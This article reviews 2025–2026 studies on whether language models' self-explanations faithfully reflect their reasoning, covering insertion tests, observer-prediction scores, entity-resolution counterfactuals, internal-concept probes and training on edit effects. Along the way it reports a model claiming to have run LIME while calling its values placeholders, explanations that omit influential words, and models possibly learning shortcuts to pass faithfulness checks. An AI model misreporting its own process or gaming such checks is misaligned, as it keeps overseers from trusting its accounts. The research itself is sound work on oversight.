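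Another text described an older man sweeping the ground and a person entering a building. Asked whether the man was outdoors, the model at first gave "neutral" a probability of 99.8%. When the building was described as "greyish", the model gave "outdoors" 93.8%, but its explanation cited only the sweeping. Siegel and colleagues count that explanation as unfaithful. Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroFaith*, object to such tests because an inserted word can make the model rely on a different part of the text. Adding "greyish" may have led the model to base its new answer on the sweeping. Even so, the explanation left out a word that changed the answer.

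An early version of the insertion test recorded how often explanations mention the words that changed the answer. A model could get a perfect score by repeating the whole question in every explanation. Siegel and colleagues therefore correlate two yes-or-no values over all insertions, where I records whether the word changed the answer and E whether the explanation mentions it:

phi-CCT = corr(I, E)

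A model now earns no credit for mentioning every inserted word or for mentioning none. But the score depends on how often the inserted words change the answer, and random words rarely do. On one dataset, only 1.4% of them changed Qwen2.5-72B's answer.

In a hypothetical example, 20 of 1,000 inserted words change a model's answer. The model's brief explanations mention 50% of those 20 words and 10% of the other 980, while its long explanations mention 90% and 50%. The two rates differ by 40 percentage points in both styles, but the brief explanations score 0.18 and the long ones 0.11. The long ones score lower because they mention more of the words that don't change the answer, and those words are by far the most common. If half of the inserted words changed the answer, both styles would score 0.44.

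To remove this effect, Siegel and colleagues prompt each model with five different instructions about length. They plot the share of influential words mentioned against the share of other words mentioned, and measure the area under the curve. An area of 0.5 would mean that the mentions carry no information about which words were influential, and in the invented example the area is 0.78. They tested 75 models, and within each family the larger instruction-tuned models scored higher. The questions were about everyday common sense, where a model's real reasons are usually the ones people like to read. The trend might not hold for a model whose training rewarded hiding its reasons.

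### Explanations that help an observer

In the test that *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* proposes, an observer sees a question, the model's answer and a related question, and predicts the model's answer to the related one, first without the explanation and then with it. If A is the share of correct predictions, the score is

NSG = (A with explanation − A without) / (1 − A without)

If explanations raise an observer's accuracy from 70% to 79%, the NSG is 0.09/0.30, or 30%, so the explanations removed 30% of the observer's errors. The related questions were real records from the same dataset that differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age and cholesterol. The observers were five other language models.

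The study covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all since replaced by newer versions. On 7,000 pairs of questions, every model's explanations made predictions more accurate, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points (an NSG of 11% to 37%).

The researchers then replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. NSG was between 30.2% and 35.9% with the models' own explanations and between 28.0% and 33.2% with the replacements. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, but the replacements gave 88% to 95% of the same gain. So most of the benefit seems to come from reading any sensible reasons for the answer, probably because different models answer such questions for similar reasons. The study is good evidence that explanations help with prediction, but weaker evidence that models report something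 only they have access to.

Averages also hide some bad failures, as between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men when swerving would have killed four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. After the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. NSG was only 6% on these dilemmas, compared with 43% on diabetes records.

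Some of the shortfall arises because models do not always give the same answer to the same question. But an observer who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would have reached an NSG of 78%, well above the measured 36%.

### Matching records of cameras and books

Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) got a less favourable result in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* Entity resolution means deciding whether two records, such as two camera listings, describe the same thing. The researchers gave this task to ChatGPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1 8B on ten datasets. In the same reply as its answer, each model had to score the features and edit the records so that the answer would change. The prompts specified the form of the explanation but not the method for producing it.

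When the edits changed whole fields, such as a camera's model name, the self-explanations had a validity of 0.63 to 0.81, while post-hoc tools and hybrids of the two approaches reached 0.82 to 1. The post-hoc attributions also did better when the researchers removed the top-ranked fields and measured how well the model still matched records. The area under the resulting performance curve, where lower is better, was below 0.1 for the post-hoc tools and 0.15 to 0.32 for the models' own scores.

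One of the tools, CERTA, reached a validity of 1 on every dataset. If the model classifies records u and v as not matching, CERTA looks for a third record that the model does match with v, then copies values from that record into u until the answer flips. A perfect score is almost guaranteed because CERTA has already tested the change on the model. A model that writes a counterfactual in a single reply can't test it first. The gap in validity is therefore partly due to this testing, and a fairer comparison would let the model test its own counterfactuals with the same number of runs.

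Ellmer, a hybrid method from Teofili and colleagues, collects the features that a model's explanations name most often under three different prompts, then has a post-hoc tool search only those features. The results were nearly as good as those of a full search and took up to ten times less computation. The models' explanations therefore helped narrow the search, even though many of the counterfactuals the models wrote themselves failed.

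The explanations also depended on how the researchers asked for them. Correlations between a model's rankings under different prompts were often between 0 and 0.5 for Claude and Llama, and about 0.6 for ChatGPT-5. When the researchers asked how the models had computed their scores, ChatGPT-5 usually claimed to have run LIME and quoted its formulas, but several of its replies described the values as "illustrative placeholders". Claude described a rule of thumb and said it had not run LIME. Llama's account changed from one record to the next.

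### The first few important words

In another study, the words that models chose to explain their answers did better than post-hoc attributions. In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl and Eberle asked four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters to classify texts, including film reviews and news articles about forced labour. After each correct answer, they had the model list the words that supported it. They then masked these words and tracked the gap in probability between the correct answer and the alternative.

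Over the first 5% to 10% of tokens masked, the gap narrowed fastest when the masked words were the models' own choices rather than those ranked highest by two gradient-based methods, Gradient×Input and layer-wise relevance propagation. In the long news articles, the gradient-based methods often gave high scores to the start-of-text marker, dates or publishers' names. Such tokens may matter to the model's internal processing, but a reader learns little from them about the evidence for forced labour.

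A list of words has no order, so Brandl and Eberle ranked the listed words by how much damage masking each one did. The post-hoc methods used their own rankings. When the researchers masked the models' words in random order, the effect was weaker and the steep early drop disappeared. The lists did contain words that the answer depended on, but finding out which ones took further runs of the model. Re-ranking the post-hoc methods' top words in the same way would show how much of the lists' advantage came from the ranking.

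In a fairer comparison, the models' words did at least as well as words people chose, which the researchers ranked in the same way.

### Looking for the explanation inside the model

Bhan and colleagues argue that tests of inputs and outputs measure only whether a model is consistent with itself. Their method, NeuroFaith, extracts the concepts that an explanation names and looks for them in the model's internal values.

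In one task, the model completes statements that require two steps, such as one about the country of origin of the director of the film *Persona*. If the model answers "Sweden" and explains that Ingmar Bergman directed the film, NeuroFaith checks whether "Ingmar Bergman" appears in the early processing of the statement, using a tool that turns internal values into words. For correct answers, the name in the explanation appeared there in 48% of cases for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 and in 69% for the 27-billion-parameter version.

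The tool may miss a name, so a missing name does not prove that the explanation is false. A name that does appear may also play no part in the answer. Even when the models answered correctly, the correct intermediate name appeared only 48% to 65% of the time. Bhan and colleagues suggest that a model may sometimes link the film directly to the country. An explanation that mentions Bergman would then be factually correct but would misdescribe how the model reached its answer.

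For text classification, NeuroFaith tests influence more directly by removing a concept from the model's internal values and measuring how the probability of the predicted class changes. The score is the share of concepts named in the explanation that affect the prediction, so an explanation that names one minor influence and omits the decisive one can still score 100%. On news articles that the models classified correctly, the small, medium and large versions of Gemma 2 scored 55%, 96% and 74%, with no steady trend by size.

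### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What the model wrote | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* | Reasons in free text | No explanation | Explanations removed 11% to 37% of observers' errors |
| Teofili and colleagues | Scores and edited records | Tools that rerun the model many times | The tools did better |
| Brandl and Eberle | A list of words, which the researchers ranked by rerunning the model | Gradient-based scores without reruns | The model's words did better at first |
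| Siegel and colleagues | Reasons in free text | Other models | Larger models did better |
| Bhan and colleagues | Reasons in free text | The model's internal values | For correct two-step answers, 48% to 69% matched |

The results seem to conflict largely because the studies make different comparisons. Explanations can help observers and still be worse than what a thorough search would find. In the two studies with post-hoc tools, the better explanations were the ones refined by rerunning the model. CERTA kept the edits that worked, and Brandl and Eberle moved the most damaging words to the front. Neither study shows how a model's unaided explanation compares with a post-hoc method that has the same number of runs.

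Differences between models are a less likely cause of the conflict, because both of those studies included Llama 3.1 8B. Size seems to matter up to a point. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the smallest Qwen and Gemma models gave the most misleading explanations, and faithfulness rose steadily with size among the Qwen models but showed no clear trend among the proprietary ones. This fits the upward trend that Siegel and colleagues found if the benefit of size levels off in stronger models, though their use of a different test may also explain the difference in results.

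The tasks also have different requirements. An explanation that age raises the risk may be enough to help an observer with a medical record. To give a valid counterfactual, the model must find the exact point at which its answer changes, which is harder. A model could easily succeed at one task and fail at the other.

Faithfulness metrics can conflict even when the model, task and explanations are the same. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) used these metrics to choose which of a model's explanations to include as examples in later prompts. The metrics often disagreed substantially, so the choice of metric affected which explanations the researchers selected and how much those explanations helped.

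### Training on the measured effects of edits

Different training might tie a model's explanations to its computation if ordinary training does not. One obstacle is that nobody has a set of explanations known to be true. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) used an attribution method to find influential words, wrote explanations based on those words, and trained models on these explanations. It calls them "pseudo-faithful" because any error in the attributions passes into the training data.

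In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) used the measured effects of interventions to train models to explain themselves. In one experiment, they added a line such as "Hint: A" to a multiple-choice question, ran the model with and without the hint, and recorded both answers. They trained a copy of the model to state whether removing the hint would change the answer, and to what. If the original model chose A with the hint and B without it, the correct report was that the answer would change to B.

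Before this training, Qwen3-8B gave a fully correct report for 8.9% of questions and rarely predicted any change. After training, it was right for 83.4% of new questions. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same examples to explain Qwen, reached 58.1%. Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own workings.

A model's advantage in explaining itself may be better described as similarity than as privileged access to its own workings. In a related experiment, models learned to describe which inputs activate an internal feature of Llama 3.1 8B. The older Llama 3 8B did this as well as Llama 3.1 8B itself. Li and colleagues found that an explainer's success depended on how closely its internal values resembled those of the model it was explaining.

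The training examples describe the original model, but training produces a new one that may answer differently. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) examines which of the two the new model's reports describe. A penalty during training kept the new model's answers close to the original's, though some still changed. Where the two models behaved differently, the reports matched the new model 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgements of people's stories and 63% for refusals of requests. Without the penalty, the reports matched the original model better.

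They also copied internal values from one run of the model into another. Copies that changed the answer tended to change the report in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model trained without the penalty. This suggests that the answer and the report rely on some of the same computation, which ordinary training does not ensure. But each model was trained and tested on only one type of cue.

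### From a correct prediction to an honest explanation

A model's report that its answer would change to B without the hint is a counterfactual. It shows that the hint was necessary for the original answer, but not how the hint affected the model. To get this report, someone also has to ask about the hint specifically, and a person puzzled by an answer usually doesn't know which part of the prompt to ask about.

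In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer yes or no when asked whether an inserted word had changed their decision. The correlation between the models' predictions and the words' actual influence rose from near zero to more than 0.66. But when asked for an ordinary explanation, the models still had trouble mentioning the words they had correctly identified as influential.

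Cheah and colleagues also trained the models on their explanations. A model received a reward if its explanation mentioned an insertion that had influenced its answer, or left out one that had not. Suppose a question asks why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and adding "secretly" changes the answer from "to be helpful" to "to take credit". The explanation has to mention "secretly" to earn the reward. This training raised phi-CCT from near zero to as much as 0.664, and to 0.691 on a dataset that was not part of the training.

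The improvement carried over poorly between types of edit. Training on random words gave Llama, but not Qwen, some ability to disclose the influence of a user's stated opinion. Training on opinions did not help either model with random words. Models might also learn to pass the test through shortcuts. Siegel and colleagues warn that a model trained on insertions could learn to mention only adjectives and adverbs. Cheah and colleagues looked for two other shortcuts, very short explanations and copying from the prompt, and found no sign that these explained the gains.

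*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports broader transfer. The researchers trained models on the results of many edits to prompts, then tested them on hints, which the training had not included. Both trained models predicted the effects of hints substantially better than the untrained one. This is encouraging, but predicting the effect of a specified edit is still easier than stating the right reason unaided.

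Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, raise a more general objection to explanations that a model learns to write in order to pass a check. They discuss a method in which one copy of a model describes an internal state in English and another copy reconstructs the state from the description. A successful reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information to identify the state, but the text could still be wrong about what the state does.

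Training a model on the measured effects of prompt edits uses a more relevant check, because running the edited prompt shows whether the model's report about the edit is false. But the check covers only the edits that researchers thought to try, so a model that reports hints accurately may still leave out a bias that nobody tested.

When someone already knows which edit to test, rerunning the model with that edit is more reliable than asking for a report. Trained reports are more useful when there are too many possible edits to run, since they can help people choose which to try first. Li and colleagues say that in high-stakes settings, people must check such reports with more rigorous methods, including counterfactual experiments.
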